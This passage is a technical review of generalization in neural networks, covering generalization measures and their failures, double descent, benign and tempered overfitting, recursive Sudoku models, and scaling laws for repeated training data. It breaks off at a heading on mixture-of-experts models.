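Each measure's score is its Kendall rank correlation with the networks' generalization gaps, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it is unrelated to the gaps, and −1 if it orders every pair backwards. One setting can dominate this score. A measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. A second score is therefore the average correlation among networks that differ in a single setting, taken over all seven settings, which lowers the depth-only score to 0.11.

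| Measure | All networks | Average over the seven settings | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

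The VC-dimension and spectral-norm bounds rise with depth, but the deeper networks in this pool had smaller generalization gaps, so both bounds predicted almost the exact opposite of the effect of added layers. Dropout caused a similar problem because more of it usually shrank the gap while the weight norms grew. The sharpness measures, which depend on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before training error passes 10%, predicted the gap best overall.

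*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure's average performance can hide complete failures. The team compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks for each setting, and discarded pairs whose generalization gaps differed by no more than chance. Over 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of settings.

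The measures failed most often when the architecture changed. When only the depth changed, many measures failed for most pairs of settings. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Width had so little effect on the generalization gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were clear enough to use. Most measures correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap, but some based on Frobenius norms rose with the amount of data in small, shallow networks.

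Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how a valid bound can mislead. A standard bound for classifiers with the largest possible margin depends on the length of the weight vector, but doubling the vector changes no prediction. The length reflects the difficulty of the task only if the training rule fixes the vector's scale, so changing the rule can break that link.

### What no measure can do

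In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that any estimate of a network's true error, including those not yet devised, is often inaccurate if it uses only the training set and the trained function. When the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, every such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and task. For an architecture with a VC dimension of ten million, this covers every training set of up to five million examples.

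When there is too little data to learn every task in a class, no valid bound can be tight for every task and training algorithm. For any such bound, one possible algorithm picks, among all functions with zero training error, the one with the lowest bound. This algorithm must have high error on some task, so the bound on the function it picks there must also be high. The correct function for that task also has zero training error, so its bound is at least as high. If a second algorithm returns the correct function, its true error is zero and the bound is far too large.

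A measure that also uses the training algorithm can avoid this problem, but only if the algorithm is limited in what it can learn. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error reliably estimates its error on new data, but it learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn enough of the parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, then no estimate of its error is accurate to within 25 percentage points on every task. Tight bounds therefore need assumptions about the data as well as the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge debate over which published bounds the theorem covers, partly because some include conditions on the data.

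### Measures that move when the network does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from a trained network are fragile, meaning that small changes to training alter the measure drastically but barely affect the test error. Their main example is the path norm, one of the better performers in the table above, on a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 10⁵ for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it began between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude.

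The path norm kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It gradually fell under stochastic gradient descent but rose under Adam, from about 0.01 to about 1 over the whole run. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold reversed how the path norm responded to a growing share of wrong labels.

PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to the training settings, but one standard version gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors differed widely. Zhang and Louis also criticise the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022 for image classifiers. The compressed networks had a large training error, which rose towards their test error as the training set grew and accounted for most of the bound. The complexity term barely changed with training set size or between datasets. Zhang and Louis argue that such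 a bound is tight because it measures the quality of the compressed network, which explains little about why the original generalises.

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. Like Wilson's weights P(h), this probability is fixed before training, but it is the total for all functions that fit the data. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked their test errors as n grew. It is computed with a Gaussian process that approximates an infinitely wide network, so it cannot reflect differences between optimisers or any benefit from learning features. Defenders of the older measures reply that a good measure should change with the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this, but object when the measure changes and the network's predictions do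 not.

### Bounds without an explicit penalty for size

Some recent bounds do not depend on the network's architecture. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, bound the test loss by a constant, independent of depth and width, times the average distance from each test example to the nearest training example. However, the theorem holds only when there are no more training examples than input coordinates, so it does not cover CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each. It also applies only to one particular solution, which the proof constructs without gradient descent. The first layer of that solution does all the fitting and later layers only copy its output, so the error does not grow with depth.

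Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, bound the error in terms of the network size the task requires. Suppose a two-layer network of width M₀, with weights between −1 and 1, can classify all the data correctly with some confidence. A network of larger width M that minimises the training loss then has an error of at most a constant times M₀/M, plus terms that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound therefore improves with extra width and, independently, with extra data. They also prove that, for some tasks, every network that minimises the training loss generalises poorly when trained on fewer than about M₀ examples. For deeper networks, they show only that sufficient sizes exist, not how large they are.

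Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own complexity, which they call its Riemannian dimension. The idea extends the weighted finite-class bound. Instead of the prior weight of a single function, they use the total weight of all functions that behave almost like it, so a network with many near-equivalents has low complexity. For a fully connected network whose layer l has width d_l, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

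gap ≲ √( (1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) · r_(l−1) )

Here r_(l−1) is the effective rank of the features that enter layer l, a smoothed count of the directions in which those features vary across the data. It can be fractional and ignores directions with very little variation. For ten layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives 20 at full rank, 2 at an effective rank of 10, and 0.2 at an effective rank of 0.1. The bound is therefore informative only when the features are strongly compressed.

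Li and Xu report that the effective rank fell close to zero in most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that larger networks had a lower Riemannian dimension, that training reduced the rank of the features, and that stochastic gradient descent with momentum favoured solutions with a low Riemannian dimension. If these results hold widely, a bound based on Riemannian dimension would correctly predict the effect of network size, unlike one based on the VC dimension.

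The guarantee that Li and Xu prove without further conditions uses features from the whole data distribution as well as from the training set, so nobody can compute it from the training set alone. The computable version assumes that the training features reveal the same main directions as the full distribution, down to a certain resolution. They leave open whether ordinary regularity of the features implies this. Even if this were proved, the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues would apply to a bound computed from the training set and the trained function, so the bound would still be loose for many other tasks and training methods.

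### What capacity measures are still good for

With enough data, capacity bounds give a guarantee that holds for any task and any training method. Linear classifiers with few inputs meet this condition, as do the small networks that regression theory recommends. Such guarantees stop roughly at the VC dimension, since with fewer training examples than half of it, no measure based on the training set and the trained function can predict overfitting accurately in every case.

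A held-out test set is far better than a capacity bound for estimating the error of one particular network. The trained network does not depend on the test images, so the 1.2-point Hoeffding bound for a single function and 10,000 examples applies to it, whatever the architecture. But as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, a test set does not explain why the network generalises or predict the error for a different depth or training method.

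Capacity measures can also suggest what to restrict during training. In the linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, low test error and a non-vacuous bound. That bound applies to the restricted classifier but does not explain why the original one worked. Graf and colleagues placed norm limits on a ResNet18, but their bound remained vacuous, so the evidence that the limits did no harm came from the test images.

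## Why test error can fall as networks outgrow their data

Capacity bounds grow with network size, yet larger networks often do better on new data. Part of the explanation is a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As a model grows, its test error first follows the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

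### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough that the whole test-error curve has a formula. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) study a target that is a weighted sum of N features plus noise of variance σ². The features are isotropic, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, here 1. The true coefficients have squared length r², and the model estimates them from n examples.

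With fewer features than examples, there is a single best fit. With more, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the method takes the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution. Write γ for N/n, the number of parameters per example. As N and n grow together, the error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ² approaches

σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r² (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

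The σ² terms come from fitting noise, and the r² term comes from missing part of the true signal. The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 5, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 5.

| Parameters per example | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total | Squared length of the fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
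| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

At the threshold, exactly one coefficient vector fits the labels, including their noise. Some combinations of features barely vary across the n examples, so fitting the noise along them requires very large coefficients, which cause large errors on new inputs.

Past the threshold, adding features lets the model fit the same labels with smaller coefficients. Fitting a label of 1 with one feature equal to 1 takes a coefficient of 1. With a hundred such features, each coefficient can be 0.01, and their squared length drops from 1 to 0.01. The noise therefore does less harm as N grows. But n examples cover only n of the N directions in which the true coefficients could point. The shortest fit is zero in all the others, so it misses a share 1 − n/N of the signal.

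In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as that of the best small model. The lowest error beyond the threshold is about 3.5, at 1.8 parameters per example, compared with 1.0 at 0.5 parameters per example. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error always lies below the threshold when the features are isotropic and the model includes every feature that matters. In this set-up, each added feature also brings another true coefficient to estimate, so the problem gets harder as the model grows.

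Other set-ups reverse the ranking. If the model lacks many of the features that matter, adding some reduces the approximation error, and the curve's lowest point can lie beyond the threshold. If the features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, each new feature adds information about those variables, and the error can keep falling however large N becomes.

### The peak in neural networks

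Belkin and colleagues first studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They trained these networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The classifier had no predictive ability with 10,000 random features, but with many more, its test error fell below that of the best small model.

Belkin and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer network on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the network had 40,000 numbers to match, and the interpolation threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. By the same count, ImageNet would need about a billion parameters, yet the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted 95% of ImageNet's random labels with far fewer. The count suits the squared loss that Belkin and colleagues used, which requires every output to match its target, whereas correct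 classification only requires the right class to score highest.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with close to zero training error. Unlike VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the true labels and on how long training lasts. They conjecture that enlarging a model reduces test error when its effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error when the two are close.

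They tested this on versions of ResNet18 of varying width, each trained for up to 4,000 epochs, and on smaller convolutional networks and Transformers. In some runs they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels. Three of their findings bear on overfitting:

- On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. Wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak and moved it towards larger networks, since noisier data are harder to fit. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise.
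- With 20% of the labels wrong, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again as training went on. A medium-sized network that could barely fit the data followed a plain U over time, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks kept improving.
- More data could hurt. Extra examples move the threshold to the right, so a model that was safely past it may end up on the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

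The conjecture doesn't define "well below" or "well above", and Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to predict how wide the risky interval would be. They also found that stopping training at the best moment often removes the peak in test error, although the peak remained on CIFAR-100 without label noise.

### Tuned regularisation removes the peak

Most demonstrations of double descent use little or no regularisation. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the peak in test error survives when regularisation is tuned optimally. It studies ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the sum of squared training errors.

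For isotropic Gaussian features, the best λ is Nσ²/r², however many examples there are. With that choice, the expected error beyond σ² is the average, over training sets, of

σ² Σ 1/(s_i² + Nσ²/r²)

where the s_i are the singular values of the matrix of training inputs, which measure how far the inputs spread in each direction. Adding an example never lowers a singular value, so no term in the sum can grow. More data therefore never hurts. A companion theorem fixes the problem, lets the model see N random projections of the input, and shows that with the best λ a larger N never hurts either.

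At 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 5 parameters per example, the best penalty lowers the errors in the regression example from 1.0, 9.0, 10.5 and 4.25 to about 0.7, 1.6, 2.0 and 4.2, which removes the peak. The error still rises with N because the number of true coefficients also rises, whereas the companion theorem holds the task fixed. The best λ depends on σ² and r², which are unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by cross-validation works equally well for large samples.

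The guarantee does not hold for all data. Suppose 98% of inputs use one coordinate and always have the label 1, while the other 2% use a second coordinate and have the label +20 or −20 at random. A single λ cannot shrink the useless second coefficient without shrinking the useful first one. The best achievable error is slightly higher with two examples than with one (8.18 versus 8.16).

The evidence for networks is experimental. The test error of five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 fell almost steadily with width when weight decay was tuned for each width, and no single strength of weight decay suited every width. A peak in test error is therefore often a sign of too little regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers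 improve with size, and adequate regularisation may be part of the reason.

### Two kinds of growth on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from plotting two different kinds of growth on the same axis. In their clearest case, a decision-tree experiment by Belkin and colleagues, the parameter count rises first by adding leaves to one tree and then, once that tree can grow no further, by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, test error followed a U or levelled off as leaves were added, and fell throughout as trees were added. The peak occurs exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier moves or removes it.

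A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Once there are more raw features than training examples (n), the minimum-norm solution is identical to ordinary least squares on n new features, which a separate step builds from the training inputs without using the labels. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at n, and adding raw features only improves the n features that the model uses.

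Curth and colleagues put both kinds of growth on one scale by measuring the effective number of parameters. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A model that averages the k nearest neighbours has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression became U-shaped.

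In the regression table, the effective number of parameters per example equals the noise column, because the noise variance is 1. It drops from 10 just past the threshold to 0.25 at five parameters per example. The measure is so close to the noise part of the error that some of the agreement with the classical curve follows from how the measure is defined. The argument is therefore stronger as a case against measuring complexity by raw parameter counts than as support for the classical curve. Curth and colleagues leave open whether parameter counts in deep networks also combine two separate axes of complexity.

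### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Double descent concerns model size. A related question is how much harm interpolation does as the data grow without limit. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods into those three categories of overfitting by their error in that limit. "Overfitting" here means only that the model fits noise, whether or not this does harm.

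| Type | Error with unlimited data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible | a weighted average of the labels in which a training point's weight becomes infinite at that point |
| Tempered | above the lowest possible, but better than guessing | copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | no better than guessing, or unlimited in regression | a polynomial with n coefficients through n noisy points |

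The benign method fits each noisy label with a narrow spike and follows the local average everywhere else, whereas the polynomial has to bend its whole curve to reach each point. The nearest-neighbour rule's error falls between theirs. If 10% of training labels are wrong on a task with clear-cut answers, the nearest example is mislabelled about 10% of the time, so the rule errs on about 10% of new inputs, however many training examples there are.

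Overfitting appears to be tempered in deep networks trained to zero training error. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, with some training labels flipped. As the training set grew, test error settled at a level above zero that rose with the share of flipped labels. On a two-class digit task, a fully connected network's overfitting was benign after one epoch and tempered once the network reached zero training error.

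Many theorems nevertheless prove that interpolation is benign, but they usually assume that the number of input coordinates grows with n, as in the Gaussian regression of Koehler and colleagues. Real images have a fixed number of coordinates. High dimension still helps. For one common family of methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, the excess error that remains with unlimited data shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of coordinates.

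### Why learning favours simple functions

The main explanation for these results is simplicity bias. Many functions fit the training data, and training tends to find a simple one. A larger hypothesis class can help because it may contain a simpler function that fits. Belkin and colleagues fitted a function of one variable to ten points using random ReLU features. With 40 features, the curve was jagged and the coefficients had a norm of about 695, while with 4,000 features the curve was smoother and the norm was 159.

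The preference for the shortest fit has to suit the task. In the isotropic example, the true coefficients point in no special direction, so the shortest fit loses signal and a small model does better. When the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, choosing the shortest fit can be the best available rule.

One explanation for this preference is the optimiser. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero changes the coefficients only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent converges to it, even though the loss has no term that penalises large coefficients. The same reasoning applies to a network whose weights barely move during training, because its output is nearly linear in the weights. The theory is less complete for networks whose features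 change a great deal, but researchers have shown for particular losses and architectures that gradient methods favour solutions with low norm, low rank or large margins, or solutions in flat regions of the loss.

Networks generalise under many different optimisers, which weakens this account. Wilson cites work in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as training on the usual random batches. In other work, drawing weights at random until a draw fitted the data also gave competitive results. This method is feasible only for small problems, because the chance that a random draw fits the data falls quickly as the number of examples grows. Its success still suggests that the architecture itself makes simple functions easy to find.

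### The deep lifts theorem

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) took this second account to its limit by removing the optimiser. Its learner picks uniformly at random, with no preference for simplicity, from all settings of a ReLU network's weights between −M and M that fit all n training labels to within a small tolerance τ.

Let the network have L layers of width w. Suppose that the labels contain no noise, and that some smaller network, with L₀ layers of width w₀, matches the true function to within τ/2 everywhere. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network is off by more than τ is at most of order

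w₀ L₀ · w L / n

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of inputs and outputs. Nobody needs to know the small network. The bound holds for any that qualifies, so the one that gives the lowest value sets the rate.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. The first is the volume of bad networks, which are wrong on more than a fraction t of new inputs. Each bad network fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). Averaged over random draws of the examples, bad networks that fit the data fill at most a fraction e^(−tn) of the space.

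The second volume is that of the good networks, and the proof shows it is large enough by "lifting" the small network into the large one. Lifting first adds layers that copy their input until the small network has L layers, then places the result in the first w₀ units of each layer of the large network. The weights between those units must stay within a narrow interval around their original values. The weights from those units to the spare ones must be close to zero, and the spare units' biases close to −M, so that the spare units receive negative inputs and their ReLUs output zero. The weights leaving a spare unit can then take any value, because they multiply zero.

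With w = 1,000 and w₀ = 10, each layer has a million weights, and 990,000 of them are free. Only about w₀wL weights in the whole network face any restriction. If each restriction shrinks the allowed range by at most a factor q, the lifted networks fill at least a fraction q^(−w₀wL) of the space. Among networks that fit the data, the bad share is therefore at most

q^(w₀wL) · e^(−tn)

This becomes negligible once tn exceeds w₀wL ln q. The small network's depth affects ln q because a disturbance in an early layer can grow at every later one, so deeper networks need exponentially narrower intervals.

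For a ten-layer network of width 1,000 and a small network with three layers of width 10, the product w₀L₀wL is 300,000, while the VC dimension of the large network is of order 100 million, ignoring logarithms. With a tolerance of one millionth, the omitted logarithm alone multiplies the 300,000 by more than 20. The bound shows that an oversized network generalizes much better than its capacity suggests, but because the bound grows with w and L, it doesn't predict the second descent, in which a larger network does better.

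Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result for weights restricted to a fixed list of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to wrong labels and to continuous weights, for which an exact copy of the small network would have zero volume. To handle wrong labels, their proof adds a small block of units that produces a narrow spike at each mislabeled example and leaves the function unchanged elsewhere. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong and the width is w, the bound on the error is roughly wε, which resembles tempered overfitting. At width 1,000, however, the bound is vacuous if 1% of the labels are wrong.

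Madhow and Wang say the main limitation is that the learner is unrealistic. Nobody can sample weights this way for a network of useful size, and gradient descent may favour a different part of the set of fitting weights. The theorem still shows that some simplicity bias can come from sources other than the optimiser.

### The case that deep learning is not special

Wilson argues that double descent and benign overfitting also occur outside deep learning, and that older theory explains both. A 150th-order polynomial with Wilson's penalty on higher powers gives a sensible curve when the data have structure, although it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment on partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels. It fits every label, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually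 as the share of wrong labels grows. Papers on simple models showed double descent as early as 1989.

In Wilson's account, the weighted version of the finite-class bound covers all these cases. Larger networks can also be more strongly biased toward simple functions, because flat solutions take up a larger share of their parameter space.

To support this, Wilson uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In a ResNet18 and a linear model, it rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error. Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression, and so cannot explain double descent there. The isotropic example supports their objection. As N grows, the data determine n directions more sharply, but the number of directions stays at n. Wilson's linear model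 instead used features that were each a noisy copy of the target, so the measure may track test error only for some data.

Wilson also leaves open why larger networks have the stronger preference, and accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, especially in learning its own features. The linear models, whose features are fixed, reproduce the shape of the curve but cannot explain how a network learns features in which the simple function is also the right one.

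## Overfitting of large models on scarce data

When training data are scarce, a larger network can still have a higher error on new data. This has happened recently in networks trained to solve puzzles from a thousand examples and in language models trained on the same text many times.

### Two layers or four

Sudoku-Extreme is a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. Each training puzzle comes with 1,000 reshuffled copies, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which solves such puzzles by applying one small network repeatedly.

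The network keeps a draft answer and a separate scratch state. In each cycle it updates the scratch state six times, using the puzzle and the draft, and then revises the draft once. Three cycles apply the same two layers 21 times, for a depth of 42 layers. Training then compares the draft with the solution, adjusts the weights and continues from the same draft, for up to 16 rounds per puzzle.

This version has 5 million parameters and solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. A version with four layers and three scratch updates per cycle has a similar depth, 48 layers, but 10 million parameters, and it solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits because a thousand puzzles are too few for it, while recursion adds depth without adding parameters, but offers no theory to support this. Giving the scratch state and the draft a network each also doubled the parameters and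 lowered accuracy to 82.4%.

The published comparison lists only test accuracy, which is not enough to distinguish overfitting from optimisation problems. Approximation error is probably not the cause, because a four-layer network can nearly imitate two passes through a two-layer one by using the same weights in both halves. The imitation is inexact because the puzzle re-enters the computation at every scratch update, 18 times per round with two layers and 9 times with four. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer refinements. When Jolicoeur-Martineau kept two layers but cut each round to six applications, accuracy fell to 73.7%, although that also cut the depth to 12.

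Later reruns do show overfitting in the strict sense. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained the two-layer TRM twice. Test accuracy peaked at an average of 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while training accuracy kept rising. More data also helps. They cite a rival recursive model that collapses late in training on the 1,000 puzzles but reaches 96.6% with 5,000 distinct ones.

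Parameter count is a poor explanation of these results, however. Glass and colleagues also merged the draft and the scratch state into one. Without further changes, this network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. They then turned the state into a set of running averages of past outputs, some fast and some slow, and read the answer only from the slow ones. Training accuracy fell to 95.6% and test accuracy rose to 91.2%, with the same 5 million parameters. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Two layers reused in random order solved 87.2% of the test puzzles, but the network memorised the training set when training no longer compared the draft with the solution round by round. Five million parameters are enough to memorise the puzzles, so reducing the count from ten million cannot explain why a network avoids memorising them.

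Recursion may matter more than size. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), two recurrent networks solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while a plain Transformer solved almost none. That experiment did not compare two layers with four. On other tasks, extra layers have not visibly hurt performance. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that going from 18 to 30 separate layers raised the success rate on ordinary Sudoku from 96.6% to 97.2%, while more recursion with six layers raised it from 95.8% to 98.0%. A four-layer recursive model also does well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, though it trained for twice as many epochs as the two-layer models it was compared with.

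### Why rereading breaks the Chinchilla law

A language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, predicts the loss on new text from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

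loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The law gives the best balance between the two.

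The law assumes that every token is new. If only U unique tokens exist, a developer can still reach a larger D by repeating them, and the formula counts the repeats as fresh text. In a 2023 extension, Muennighoff and colleagues gave each repeat less weight than the one before, but in their formula another pass can never increase the loss. However, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

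Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this damage directly. They trained models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on eight amounts of web text, from 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. (The largest combinations were too expensive, so the grid has gaps.) They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new, and treated the leftover loss as the cost of repetition. The simplest formula for it is

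penalty = P × R × N/U

where R is the number of repeat passes after the first, so 12 epochs make R = 11. The fitted P was 0.023. Repeated tokens still count towards D and so still reduce the data term, but each pass now also carries a cost, and that cost rises with the number of parameters per unique token. For the runs with more than one epoch, this single added constant explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 extension.

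A version with four fitted constants explained more than 99%. Its penalty is proportional to

R^1.675 × N^1.345 / U^0.855

so doubling the repeat passes more than triples the penalty, and doubling the model multiplies it by about 2.5.

### Fewer passes with a larger model

Lovelace and colleagues tested the law by training the model chosen with each formula. The table shows the three choices for one case, with 250 million unique tokens and a budget of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The measured perplexities are theirs, and the other figures are calculated from the four-constant law with their fitted constants.

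| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss if repeats were fresh | Penalty | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 2.91 | 0.28 | 24.4 | 25.31 |
| 2023 extension | 500 million | 7 | 2.93 | 0.21 | 23.2 | 23.91 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 2.96 | 0.17 | 23.0 | 22.90 |

The 280-million-parameter model would be the best of the three if repeated passes over the text did not cause overfitting. It does worse because it needs 12 passes to use up its training budget. A model two and a half times larger overfit less because it made fewer passes.

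With a fixed budget, N times the number of passes is fixed, so R × N hardly changes when a developer trades passes for parameters. The one-constant penalty would be 0.29 for the small model and 0.26 for the large one, which would leave the small model slightly ahead overall. The large model actually wins, but only because the exponent on passes, 1.675, is higher than the exponent on size, 1.345.

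With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute budget from 10¹⁹ operations widened the gap between the two scaling laws. Under the Chinchilla law, perplexity worsened from 18.95 to 20.44 as the recommended training went from 8 epochs to 10. Under the new law, it improved from 18.48 to 17.73 as the recommended model grew from 700 million parameters to 2.2 billion and training dropped from 5 epochs to 3.

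Muennighoff and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, favouring smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the baseline. The 2023 analysis took its Chinchilla constants from another team's runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation even among its own single-epoch models. Refitting the constants on the right runs raised that figure to 99%, and with the new constants the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

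The number of passes a model can make over its data before overfitting also depends on regularisation. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, which fits a Stanford finding that the best weight decay for scarce text can be ten times the usual strength. It also raised the loss of models trained on their text only once, so it helps only when repetition is heavy. With 250 million tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice under ordinary weight decay was 3 billion parameters for 2 epochs, with a perplexity of 23.13. Under strong weight decay it was 1 billion parameters for 6 epochs, with a perplexity of 20.34.

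Chai and Xiong tested the same quantity, R × N/U, in separate experiments without weight decay or dropout, and found that the extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to it (an exponent of 1.07). They also showed why studies disagree about whether large models tolerate fewer epochs. When every model trained on 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four on web text for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

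Chai and Xiong differ from Lovelace and colleagues on how to spend extra compute. They recommend raising model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving, which for 500 million tokens they predict at 164 million parameters and about five epochs. Much of the difference comes from the exponents in the penalty. If the penalty is nearly proportional to passes times parameters (R × N), swapping passes for parameters saves almost nothing, so there is little reason to prefer fewer passes. The 2.2-billion-parameter model that did best on 500 million tokens was trained on less than one token per parameter, whereas Chai and Xiong's predictions cover only models with at least five. When compute is plentiful but text is scarce, the comparison of trained models is better evidence than the predictions, though neither study covers models near the size of today's leading ones.

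Chai and Xiong also found a case where the generalisation gap is misleading. Reading each block of text many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, yet nearly closed the gap between that loss and the loss on text the model had already read.

### Mixture-of-experts models

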